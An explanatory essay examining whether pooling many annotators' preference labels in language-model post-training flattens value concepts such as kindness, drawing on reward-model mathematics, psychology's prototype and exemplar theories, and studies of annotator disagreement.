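# Does pooling many annotators' judgments reduce value concepts to bland averages?

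## How pooled labels shape a model, and what "collapse" could mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad stages. They first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Everything after that is called post-training, and it depends partly on human judgement. Annotators, whom a developer pays or recruits, compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better as a preference label. Developers usually pool, or aggregate, the labels of many annotators into one training signal without recording who gave which.

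People use value concepts such as kind, harmful, fair and respectful to evaluate things, and they apply these words differently, often for good reasons. A common worry is that if a company pools everyone's labels, its model will learn an average notion of kindness that nobody holds, and will lose the ways of being kind that only a minority recognises.

Suppose a user uploads the manuscript of a novel, says that it took her five years to write, and asks whether it is good. The novel is competent but slow. An encouraging reply, E, picks out the strongest chapters and urges her to keep going. A frank reply, F, says that the middle third drags and that no publisher is likely to take the book as it stands. A hedged reply, M, falls between the two and says that tastes differ, so some readers will enjoy the book and others may find it slow.

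Some annotators think E is the kind reply, because criticism can wait and discouragement may end the project. Others think F is, because she could lose another five years to false hope. Both groups understand the word, but each has its own reading of it, meaning one coherent way of applying a value concept. A minority reading is one that fewer than half of the annotators hold. Hardly anyone would call M the kindest thing to write to her.

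### From a label to a model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that later systems build on. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained the model to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. An annotator who ranks the replies to the novelist in the order E, M, F supplies three labels: E over M, E over F, and M over F.

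Because of cost, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each. With a single annotator on the novelist's question, the dataset contains no disagreement about it. The disagreement is spread across similar prompts, where an annotator who favours reading F judged replies about someone's poems and one who favours reading E judged replies about someone's business plan. The two readings come together only when a single model has to fit all of these labels. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that where contractors disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable".

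Merged labels don't record which annotator gave them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but that the model learning from them never receives as an input. Merged labels often omit how strongly annotators felt, too. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised September 2026) describes early projects in which annotators marked on an eight-point scale how much better one response was, but the developers kept only which response had won. An annotator who finds E slightly kinder then counts as much as one who finds it cruel. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds that a choice between two responses flattens opinion even in a dataset that keeps each annotator's labels separate.

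The labels go into a reward model, a model that gives each response a single score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns wins and losses into ratings:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}},\qquad g = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and $g$ is the gap between the two scores. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $e$ is the constant, about 2.718. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding five points to both changes nothing. If the gap is 0, each response has an even chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and about 95% if it is 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula.

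Suppose that 60 labels in 100 put E over F. For that pair alone, the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether sixty annotators are certain that E is kinder and forty are certain of F, or all hundred are undecided and would each pick E six times in ten. The formula was designed for something like the second case, in which every response has one underlying quality and the labels are noisy measurements of it. With more than two responses, a single score for each has to account for every pairing, and the scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others on average.

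The last step trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$.
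- $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and over the responses that the model itself generates. The first term is therefore the model's average score.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the one from which this stage of training starts. It is normally the product of SFT.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the new model favours responses that the reference model would rarely give.
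- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the price of moving away. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. (Some papers put $1/\beta$ in this place, which reverses the meaning of "larger".)

A reference model might answer the novelist with E 50% of the time, M 30% and F 20%. If E has the highest score, the first term is greatest when the model always answers E, because the average score includes no bonus for variety. The penalty limits this shift towards E. Rafailov and colleagues say it serves both to preserve variety and to keep the model among responses that the reward model can score accurately. The exact solution reweights the reference model's probabilities towards high-scoring responses, by an amount that depends on $\beta$ and the gaps between scores.

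Training a reward model and then optimizing the language model against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same objective but fits the language model to the labels without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, so it uses pooled labels in the same way.

Current post-training involves much more than this. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field split between mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer and supply the reward, and open-ended replies, where training still relies on preferences. The novelist's question is open-ended, since no program can verify that a reply is kind. Even for such questions, other AI models now supply many of the labels. Lambert says a human preference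 label costs a dollar or more and an AI label under a cent, and notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows in what proportion they mix the two. Companies also train models on written principles of conduct. Any of these methods, as well as pooling, could contribute to a bland reply from a released chatbot.

### Four outcomes under one name

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the danger as a collapse of acceptable alternatives into one selected target. That description fits several different outcomes, which are easiest to tell apart if we imagine a thousand novelists asking the trained model the same question.

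The model might blend the readings into a single notion of kindness, somewhere between encouragement and frankness, and all thousand replies would then be a little of each. People usually mean this when they speak of a bland prototype. In psychology, a prototype is a summary of a category's central or average member, to which people compare new cases. On the rival account, they compare new cases with exemplars, which are individual members that they remember. The sign of a blend would be half-encouraging, half-frank replies even if both camps of annotators had ranked such replies last.

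The model might instead follow the majority's reading. If 60 annotators in 100 favour E and 40 favour F, it may answer E nearly every time. Its replies would be warm and definite rather than bland, but 40 annotators in 100 would think them unkind. Such a model would agree closely with one identifiable group of annotators. If the developer recruited new annotators until more than half favoured F, the usual reply would probably flip from E to F, whereas a blended reply would shift gradually.

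A compromise can also win even if few people rank it first. For example, 45 of 100 annotators might rank E first, 40 F first and 15 M first, with everyone in the two larger groups ranking M second. M then beats E by 55 to 45 and F by 60 to 40, although 85 of the annotators would have preferred another reply. The thousand novelists all receive the hedged reply. To someone who sees only the replies, this looks like a blend, but it results from the annotators' rankings, which must show M winning its comparisons.

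M may or may not win them in any given case. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a chatbot's neutral answer to whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, which can be read as balanced or evasive. If both camps find M evasive, it loses. M can also win for a reason unrelated to disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues had instructed their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on questions with a fairly clear answer. A model's hedging is therefore weak evidence about pooling until someone has checked the annotators' instructions.

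In the remaining case, the variety survives in the model but no longer shows by default. All thousand novelists receive E, but a novelist who asks for the verdict of a blunt editor receives F at full strength. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which responses to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective, from steerability, the model's ability to adopt a stated perspective when asked. Steerability can decline or survive independently of the default. For example, an assistant might suggest recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan, and then switch. A narrow default of this sort may be acceptable. This outcome can accompany either a majority win or a compromise, because it concerns what the model can still do, not which reply it gives first. Repeating the neutral question cannot reveal whether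 the model can still give F, so a test has to ask for F directly.

Only the blend and the compromise are bland. The difference matters because the outcomes call for different remedies. A developer who finds a majority win has to decide how much weight to give different annotators' labels, while one who finds hidden variety may only need to let users say what they want.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that pooling reduces value concepts to bland averages requires four things to hold together:

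1. Annotators hold different, legitimate readings of the same value concept.
2. Pooling hides these differences from the training process.
3. The score that a reward model learns from pooled labels favours the centre, so that M outscores both E and F.
4. Training against that score removes the other readings from the model.

If the claim fails at any point, it is wrong as stated, but a different complaint may still hold. For example, if the learned score favours E over M, training may still eliminate F, and the result is a majority win.

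Evidence that readings of a value concept really differ has to come from people. Experiments on how people form and share concepts can help show whether there are distinct readings for pooling to lose, and studies of annotators can help show whether their disagreements express such readings. Not every disagreement does. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator may have no opinion and answer anyway, may form one on the spot, or may misunderstand the task. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines annotators' judgements of hateful and offensive posts, acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean that one annotator misread the post. Asking the same people again, with different wording and on different days, helps to separate these cases.

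Even a stable difference may not count as a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and they treat this as a defect in the questionnaire that the developer should fix. That is surely right for some labels, but it is less convincing for the novelist. If a developer told annotators that "kind" means "encouraging", the disagreement would disappear from the data, but only because whoever wrote the instructions had settled the dispute for everyone. Still, some variety ought to be removed, even when it reflects what people believe. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, without asserting it in half of its answers.

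Finding out whether pooling hides differences between annotators mostly means comparing merged labels with the individual labels behind them. That comparison is often impossible. HelpSteer2, a public dataset from Nvidia, contains merged scores with no annotator identities, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that preference datasets with per-annotator labels are scarce.

Whether the learned score favours the centre is partly a mathematical question about which response scores highest under a given pattern of rankings. Researchers can also test this by pooling the same labels in different ways and comparing the resulting reward models. Evidence from related tasks is weaker. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* studies classifiers, which sort posts into categories, and explicitly presents the extension to reward models as a hypothesis for others to test.

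The relevant evidence on whether training removes the other readings comes from the mathematics of the training objective and from experiments that sample a model repeatedly during training. These experiments can detect narrowing, a fall in the variety of a model's responses to the same prompt, which researchers call mode collapse when it is severe. They need to include both neutral prompts and requests for a particular perspective, or researchers will mistake hidden variety for lost variety. Some experiments, including those of Dierking and colleagues, deliberately train a model towards one side of a disagreement. This isolates the effect of optimization pressure, but because the researchers choose the direction of training, it cannot show that pooled labels would have pointed to the centre.

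Another method compares released models, the end product of training, with the variety of human opinion. Its advantage is that it tests the systems people use. But SFT, AI-generated labels and written principles shape a released model as well as pooled human preferences. A narrow or hedging reply to the novelist therefore shows that something in training produced it, but the other methods are needed to find the cause.

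## Experiments on how people form and share concepts

The fear of a bland prototype comes from the idea in psychology that a concept learned from many examples settles on their average. Psychologists have debated this idea since the 1970s. Their experiments are relevant to pooled labels because they test what people learn from conflicting examples and whether people who use the same word have the same concept in mind. Hardly any of these experiments used value words. Participants sorted dot patterns and cartoon animals, or answered questions about furniture and finches, so the results can be applied to kindness only by analogy.

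### Averages and remembered examples

In the traditional view, a concept is a definition, a list of features that every member has. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested a different view on six everyday categories, including furniture, vehicles and fruit, with 20 members each. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per word to list the attributes of things such as chairs, trucks and plums. They scored each attribute by the number of members in the category that had it, then added up the scores of each word's attributes. A word therefore scored highly if it had many attributes that other members shared.

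Other people had already rated how well each word fitted their idea of the category. The two rankings closely matched, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 is a perfect match. The five most typical vehicles, such as cars and trucks, shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical, such as skates and elevators, shared two. Almost no attribute belonged to all 20 members of any category, so people could not have produced the ratings by applying a definition.

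Prototype theory explains such results by supposing that people store a summary of the central member. Michael Posner and Steven Keele reported the classic demonstration in 1968. They made distorted copies of a dot pattern by shifting the dots at random, then trained people to sort the copies without ever showing them the original. Afterwards people classified the unseen original about as well as the copies they had practised on, and better than new copies. The worry about pooled labels depends on something like this result, because it assumes that a learner can end up with a best example that nobody supplied.

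Exemplar theory explains the same finding without assuming that people store a summary. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people judge a new case entirely from remembered examples that resemble it. On this account, people classify the unseen dot pattern well because it resembles many remembered examples.

To separate the theories, Medin and Schaffer needed a category in which the member closest to the average was not the member with the most helpful neighbours. Their best-known design has nine items in two categories, A and B. In one version the items were cartoon faces with four features, such as a long or short nose. If 1 stands for the value more common in category A and 0 for the other, the average A face is 1111. Two of the actual A faces were 1110 and 1010.

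Face 1110 matches the average on three features and face 1010 matches it on only two, so someone who compares faces with a prototype should find 1110 easier. But 1010 differs by one feature from two A faces and no B faces, while 1110 differs by one feature from one A face and two B faces. Someone who relies on remembered faces should therefore find 1010 easier. People made fewer errors on 1010, as exemplar theory predicts.

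Robert Nosofsky extended this account to features that vary by degree, such as size. The result is the generalized context model. In the example that *The generalized context model* (2012) uses, people represent the category of birds by storing individual birds. Both theories can share one formula for the similarity between two items $x$ and $y$:

$$s(x,y)=\exp\Big[-c\sum_k w_k\,|x_k-y_k|\Big]$$

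Here $x_k$ is the value of item $x$ on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is the attention that a person pays to that feature. The weights sum to 1. The sensitivity $c$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The theories differ in what they compare $x$ with:

$$S_A(x)=s(x,p_A)\ \ \text{(prototype)}\qquad\qquad S_A(x)=\sum_{y\in A}s(x,y)\ \ \text{(exemplar)}$$

The prototype model compares an item $x$ only with the category's central member, $p_A$. The exemplar model adds up the similarities between $x$ and every stored member. In both models, the probability that a person puts $x$ in category A rather than B is $S_A(x)/(S_A(x)+S_B(x))$. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* also uses the summed similarity to model how good an example of the category an item is.

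### The same examples, two learners

Suppose replies to the novelist lie on a ten-point scale of frankness. Some annotators give encouraging replies at 1 and 2 as examples of kindness, and others give frank ones at 8 and 9. A developer pools the four replies and removes the annotators' names. Which reply would each kind of learner regard as the kindest?

Suppose similarity is $\exp(-\text{distance})$, with $c=1$ and frankness as the only feature. The examples at 1, 2, 8 and 9 average 5. A prototype learner gives a reply at 5 the top score of $e^{0}=1$, but gives a reply at 2, which some annotators endorsed, only $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$. An exemplar learner gives a reply at 5 a score of $2e^{-3}+2e^{-4}\approx 0.14$, because that reply is three steps from two examples and four from the other two. It gives a reply at 2 a score of $e^{-1}+1+e^{-6}+e^{-7}\approx 1.37$.

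| Frankness of the reply | One prototype, at 5 | Stored exemplars | Two prototypes, at 1.5 and 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (encouraging) | 0.05 | 1.37 | 0.61 |
| 5 (hedged) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 8 (frank) | 0.05 | 1.37 | 0.61 |

Values can be compared only within a column. The last column is for a learner that splits the examples into two clusters, averages each cluster, and adds a reply's similarities to the two averages. This learner also averages, yet it rates the hedged reply lowest. The bland answer therefore comes from assuming that the category has a single centre, not from pooling the examples or from averaging itself.

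Storing every example doesn't guarantee that a learner avoids the bland average either, because it also has to tell the examples apart. If $c$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the exemplar learner only slightly prefers the encouraging reply (2.95) to the hedged one (2.82). If similarity instead fades with the square of the distance, enough blurring gives the middle the highest score. With $\exp(-0.02\,d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance, the hedged reply scores 3.12 and the encouraging one 2.84.

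Flannagan, Fried and Holyoak (1986), in *Distributional Expectations and the Induction of Category Structure*, tested something close to this example on people. They showed students patterns made of three coloured rectangles, described them as paintings by one artist, and then asked which of a new set were by the same artist. Each rectangle varied in one dimension over ten sizes. For some students the artist's sizes clustered around one value, while for others the extreme sizes were common and the middle ones almost absent.

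Students who saw the clustered sizes learned the pattern within 20 paintings. The other students, who saw extreme sizes, were most inclined after 20 paintings to accept middle sizes, which they had hardly seen. After 150 paintings, they accepted all sizes about equally. Another eight students saw 600 paintings over four days and correctly accepted the extremes most often.

Flannagan and colleagues concluded that people begin by expecting a category to have one peak and drop that expectation as evidence against it builds up. They acknowledged that people might instead register sizes only roughly at first, so that memories from both ends overlap in the middle, which would be the human counterpart of a low $c$. The figures of 20, 150 and 600 are not thresholds, since the students who came for four days already favoured the extremes halfway through their first session, perhaps because they had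 signed up for something demanding and tried harder. Practice on one category with several peaks also made the next such category easier to learn.

These students started with a guess at the bland centre and corrected it as they saw more examples. But they were learning about only one artist, and the paintings gave them consistent feedback. The experiment didn't involve people who disagreed about the artist's work, for example about whether the artist painted only small rectangles or large ones.

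### What individuals do

Exemplar theory dominated laboratory research for decades. Around 2000, J. David Smith and John Paul Minda pointed out that much of its support came from Medin and Schaffer's nine-item design, which researchers had used about thirty times with materials including geometric shapes, yearbook photographs and rocket ships. The design has few items, repeats them often, and groups very different items in the same category, so people have little choice but to memorise them. In Smith and Minda's own experiments, prototype models did better when the categories were larger and more coherent, particularly early in learning.

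Smith, Zakrzewski and colleagues (2016), in *Categorization*, used a task in which a few members of each category look as if they belong to the other one. A learner who averages will misplace these exceptions. People and pigeons both misplaced them at first and memorised them only later. One macaque was still getting them wrong after 60,000 trials, although two of the three macaques tested eventually learned them. Such an exception is a fair stand-in for a minority reading, in which a case is labelled "kind" although it resembles what most people call unkind. A learner who expects each category to have one centre does worst on these cases early on.

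Smith and colleagues take a side in this dispute, and they also argue that averaging is efficient. In Smith's simulations, prototype users classified 84% of cases correctly and exemplar users 80%, because an average leaves out the quirks of individual members. That advantage depends on the members scattering around a common centre. They don't do so on the frankness scale, so the average there would leave out the two readings along with the quirks.

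Nosofsky and Johansen replied that a single exemplar model can produce many of the results that seem to require prototypes, if attention and sensitivity can change with the task. The blurred exemplar learner above shows how this can happen, since it keeps every example and still favours the middle. So the shape of a response curve is poor evidence of what a person has stored.

A group average can hide how individuals judge. Suppose one annotator rates the encouraging, hedged and frank replies 9, 6 and 1 for kindness, and another rates them 1, 6 and 9. The averages are 5, 6 and 5. A researcher who saw only the averages would report that people find the hedged reply kindest, although neither annotator does. William Estes made a similar point about learning curves in 1956. If each person grasps a task suddenly but at a different time, the group's average rises smoothly even though no individual's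 performance does. In 1994 Ashby, Maddox and Lee showed that averaging can also mislead researchers who are testing theories, because a model of similarity may fit the averaged data well when it fits no single person.

Flannagan and colleagues faced this problem when their students accepted all sizes equally after 150 paintings. The flat curve could have hidden some students who had learned the extremes and others who still expected a centre. Six students leaned one way and six the other, but their scores were no more spread out than those of students who had seen only 20 paintings, so the researchers found little sign of two groups. With twelve people in each condition, the comparison had limited statistical power.

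More recent studies fit the models to one person at a time. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* (Houser, Resnick and Zeithamova, 2024), 71 students memorised which background scene went with each of eight cartoon animals. The students did not know that the animals formed two families, one paired with forests and the other with mountains. In a surprise test, they guessed the habitat of animals they had never seen.

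The prototype model best fit the answers of 41 students (58%), and the exemplar model best fit those of 14 (20%). Neither model predicted the answers of another 15 students better than chance, and both fit one student equally well. Houser and colleagues had expected more reliance on exemplars because the students' task was to remember individual animals. But students classified the two family prototypes, which they had not seen before, more accurately than the animals they had memorised. In an earlier study that taught the same kind of categories through ordinary feedback, the prototype model best fit 73% of participants and the exemplar model 10%.

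These figures are weak evidence for pessimism about pooling, because Houser and colleagues built each family around one prototype, and every training animal differed from it in exactly two of eight features. People found the centre of a category that had one, but the experiment didn't test categories with two clusters, like kindness on the frankness scale. The 20% also matter, since even here a sizeable minority of people did something different from the majority.

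People seem able to use both methods, forming a summary while keeping the examples. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, tested people repeatedly as they learned similar cartoon families. In the first half of training, the prototype and exemplar models fitted about equally well for 66% of participants. By the final test, the prototype model fitted better for 66%. Brain scans taken during learning showed activity that tracked prototypes in some regions and exemplars in others.

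The experiments described so far all used artificial materials, but Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, used photographs. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. The researchers used neural networks to turn each image into a long list of numbers, so that they could apply prototype and exemplar models to it. With the best of these representations, the two kinds of model predicted people's choices about equally well.

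A plausible reason is that a network trained to recognise objects has already placed photographs of cats near one another, so their average is a good guide to other cat photographs. Averaging the raw pixels would give a grey smear. The result therefore depends heavily on what a system averages. The midpoint between two replies on a frankness scale is a hedge, but the midpoint in a richer representation might preserve what the replies have in common, such as close attention to what this novelist needs.

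### When the best example is an ideal

Prototype and exemplar theories both tie a category's best example to its existing members. In 1985 Lawrence Barsalou questioned this for categories that people form to achieve a goal. The best food to eat on a diet, for example, has as few calories as possible, not the average number for diet food. Barsalou called such a standard an ideal.

Barsalou compared everyday categories such as fruit and furniture with goal-derived ones such as birthday presents. People rated how good an example each member was, how similar it was to the other members, how close it came to the ideal, and how often they met it as a member of the category. Similarity to other members predicted which examples people thought good in the everyday categories, as Rosch and Mervis had found, but not in the goal-derived ones. Closeness to the ideal and frequency predicted how good people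 thought an example was in both kinds of category. In a second experiment, Barsalou taught people new categories and found that either averages or ideals could determine the best example, depending on the context.

There is a good case that "kind reply" is a category of this sort. People ask for a kind reply because they want it to do something for somebody, and the better it does that, the kinder it is. On this account, the two camps of annotators have different ideals. One wants the reply to keep the novelist writing, which wholehearted encouragement does best, and the other wants it to spare her false hope, which thorough frankness does best. A hedged reply serves both aims weakly, so it would be a mediocre example of kindness under either ideal, even if it were central among the replies that people call kind.

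However, an ideal that serves its purpose extremely well need not be extreme in any visible feature. The fair way to divide a cake between two people, for example, is equally, which is the midpoint of the possible divisions. Some annotators may sincerely believe that the kindest reply to the novelist balances praise and criticism, and for them the ideal is near 5. Barsalou did not study moral concepts like kindness, so researchers still need to test whether people organise them around ideals and where those ideals lie.

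The distinction also matters for what preference labels measure. When Rosch and Mervis collected typicality ratings in a later experiment, they warned participants that the question had nothing to do with liking. Someone may prefer to own a Pekinese while agreeing that a retriever is a more typical dog. Annotators giving preference labels judge which reply they prefer, not which is more typical. There is no reason for the most average reply to win, apart from typicality bias, annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text when quality is equal. An annotator who judges by an ideal will choose whichever reply is closer to it.

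### Whether people share the concept

The case for distinct readings of kindness would be weak if people mostly agreed on what words mean and differed only on borderline cases. *Natural categories* (1978) gives some evidence that they do. In that study, thirty students judged 540 pairs of words, such as apple and fruit, on two occasions. They agreed about typical members and about things that clearly did not belong. On doubtful cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers the second time. If disagreements over kindness were all of this kind, pooling would lose very little, because individual annotators would have no settled reading.

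Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to separate that kind of wavering from stable differences. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each of them one animal or one politician. A participant assigned finches answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each question came up twice, and each time the participant also guessed how many people in 100 would give the same answer.

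When asked a question twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree on a typical question. This is what one would expect if people had different concepts and not merely unstable ones.

To count the concepts, Marti and colleagues used a statistical model that groups participants with similar answers into clusters. The number of clusters is not fixed in advance, and the model adds one only when the better fit outweighs the added complexity, given how often people contradict themselves. In samples of up to 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. They then estimated how many variants they had missed, using a formula that ecologists use for unseen species, which relies on how many turned up only once or a few times. They concluded that at least ten to thirty measurably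 different variants exist even for common nouns. The chance that two random people had the same variant ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians.

Another thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart, and their answers formed a similar number of clusters. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether they are graceful. People agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but split over whether he is interesting. Marti and colleagues caution that people may have had the same idea of Trump and different ideas of "interesting". That possibility complicates their study, but it is at least as informative for the question of value concepts, because "graceful" and "interesting" are closer to "kind" than "finch" is.

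Participants were largely unaware of this. On most questions they guessed that about two-thirds of other people would agree with them, whatever the real figure was. Even people whose answer was shared by almost nobody tended to believe they were in the majority. Participants' guesses rose only for questions on which more than about 80% actually agreed.

Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that conversation does not require identical concepts, only concepts compatible enough to avoid an open clash. They cite earlier experiments in which people agreed moderately on how similar words were, with agreement between about 0.44 and 0.66. On this view, two annotators could discuss kind replies at length without discovering that they mean different things by "kind", until somebody shows them the novelist's question and asks them to choose a reply. This is also a reason to doubt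 that developers would notice the problem by themselves, since anyone who writes "choose the kinder reply" in instructions is probably as prone as Marti's participants to assume that most people will understand it in the same way.

Each variant corresponds to a cluster of people whose answers differ from other people's by more than noise, but the difference may have no practical importance. Two people with different concepts of a finch will still point to the same bird. The number of variants also depends on the study's design, and Marti and colleagues think that more questions, or a less homogeneous group of participants, would have revealed more of them. Since people do not share a single concept even of a penguin, it is unsafe to assume that they share a single reading of kindness, though the experiments do not show how many readings there are or that each is legitimate. Researchers have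 since used the method to compare the variety of concepts in language models with that in people.

### What carries over to a reward model

A reward model differs from both of these learners because it learns from comparisons rather than from a set of kind replies, and its training doesn't make it average the winning replies. If annotators from both camps mostly prefer encouraging and frank replies to hedged ones, the best-fitting score is highest at the two ends of the frankness scale and lower in the middle.

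The usual design of a reward model is slightly closer to Barsalou's ideals than to a prototype. The model is a language model whose final layer is replaced by one that multiplies each internal feature of a reply by a weight and adds up the results, so the score keeps rising as any positively weighted feature increases. But the features are complicated functions of the text, so the score can still peak at a hedged reply if the labels favor such replies.

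In one well-documented sense, neural networks do represent categories by their averages. In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho studied networks that sort images into classes, and kept training them after they had stopped making errors on the training images. In each network's last layer, the representations of all the images in a class drew together until they almost matched the class average, while the averages of different classes moved as far apart as possible. The networks ended up assigning each image to the class with the nearest average, which in effect made them prototype learners. The researchers called this pattern neural collapse and found it across several standard network designs and image collections.

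In this collapse, the network learns to map different images to the same internal point. It does not average the images, so the collapse doesn't prove that training on pooled labels makes concepts bland. If a classifier treated "kind" as a single class, encouraging and frank replies might both end up at the same point, and the network's last layer would no longer distinguish them. Both would still count as fully kind, and a hedged reply would have no advantage over either.

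Language models also depart from the conditions under which Papyan and colleagues observed neural collapse. A model that predicts the next word has tens of thousands of classes, some far more common than others, and the same opening words can have several correct continuations. In 2024, Robert Wu and Vardan Papyan found that some features of neural collapse emerged in small language models as the models grew and trained for longer, without reaching the complete form seen in image classifiers. A reward model compares pairs of replies, so it has no classes to collapse. When annotators disagree about the same pair, it also cannot reach the error-free stage at which neural collapse appears, because it cannot score each reply above the other.

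## Studies of what is discarded when annotators' labels are merged

Marti and colleagues' study of animals and politicians suggests that people often have different concepts in mind when they use the same word. Pooling can lose those differences only if they affect the labels annotators give and the merged labels no longer show them.

Researchers first compared individual labels with merged ones in tasks simpler than judging chatbots. Dataset builders usually asked several people to label each item and kept the majority's answer. In 2021 Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and Mark Díaz showed that majority votes reflect the judgements of some social groups better than those of others, and they urged dataset builders to release individual labels. The DICES dataset of 2023 included individual labels for conversations with chatbots, along with demographic details about each rater.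 *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of this literature, treats majority voting as a primary source of discrimination in annotation. That claim is too broad for preference labels, because much of the disagreement over them has little to do with values.

### Disagreement over chatbot replies

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual labels behind two preference datasets that had previously included only merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the response with the higher score as the preferred one.

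Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. In 11% and 15% of pairs respectively, each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

To find out what people disagreed about, the researchers drew up ten categories from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then sorted 50 more pairs from each dataset into one or more of these categories, with moderate agreement. The main categories were as follows.

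| What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| What an unclear prompt was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to refuse on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

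Most of this disagreement has little to do with people's worries about value concepts. If annotators differ over whether a question about necklaces deserves 53 words or 356, merging their labels loses a preference for brevity rather than an interpretation of kindness. Disputes about refusals, such as whether a chatbot should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, are closer to those worries. But the categories don't include warmth versus candour, so if annotators had split over the encouraging reply E and the frank reply F, the researchers might have filed the dispute under length or detail.

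An annotator forced to choose between two responses must pick a winner even when both are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* removes that constraint by letting annotators accept all the replies to a prompt, or none. Twenty Malaysians from a range of ethnic and age groups judged chatbot replies to 107 prompts about contentious local matters, including religion, language and work. Each prompt had three replies, and three participants marked each reply as acceptable or not and gave a short reason.

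On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three judges accepted more than one reply. A rule that keeps only the most widely accepted reply would drop the others. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted some pragmatic advice, and two also accepted a reply that weighed moral principle against the person's career.

These are alternatives that a majority of judges accept, not minority readings that were lost. The analysis counts a reply as unsupported if only one judge in three accepted it, even if that judge had an excellent reason. In the novelist's case, the equivalent would be a group of annotators who mostly think both E and F are fine. Choosing E would then narrow what the model says, but few of them would object.

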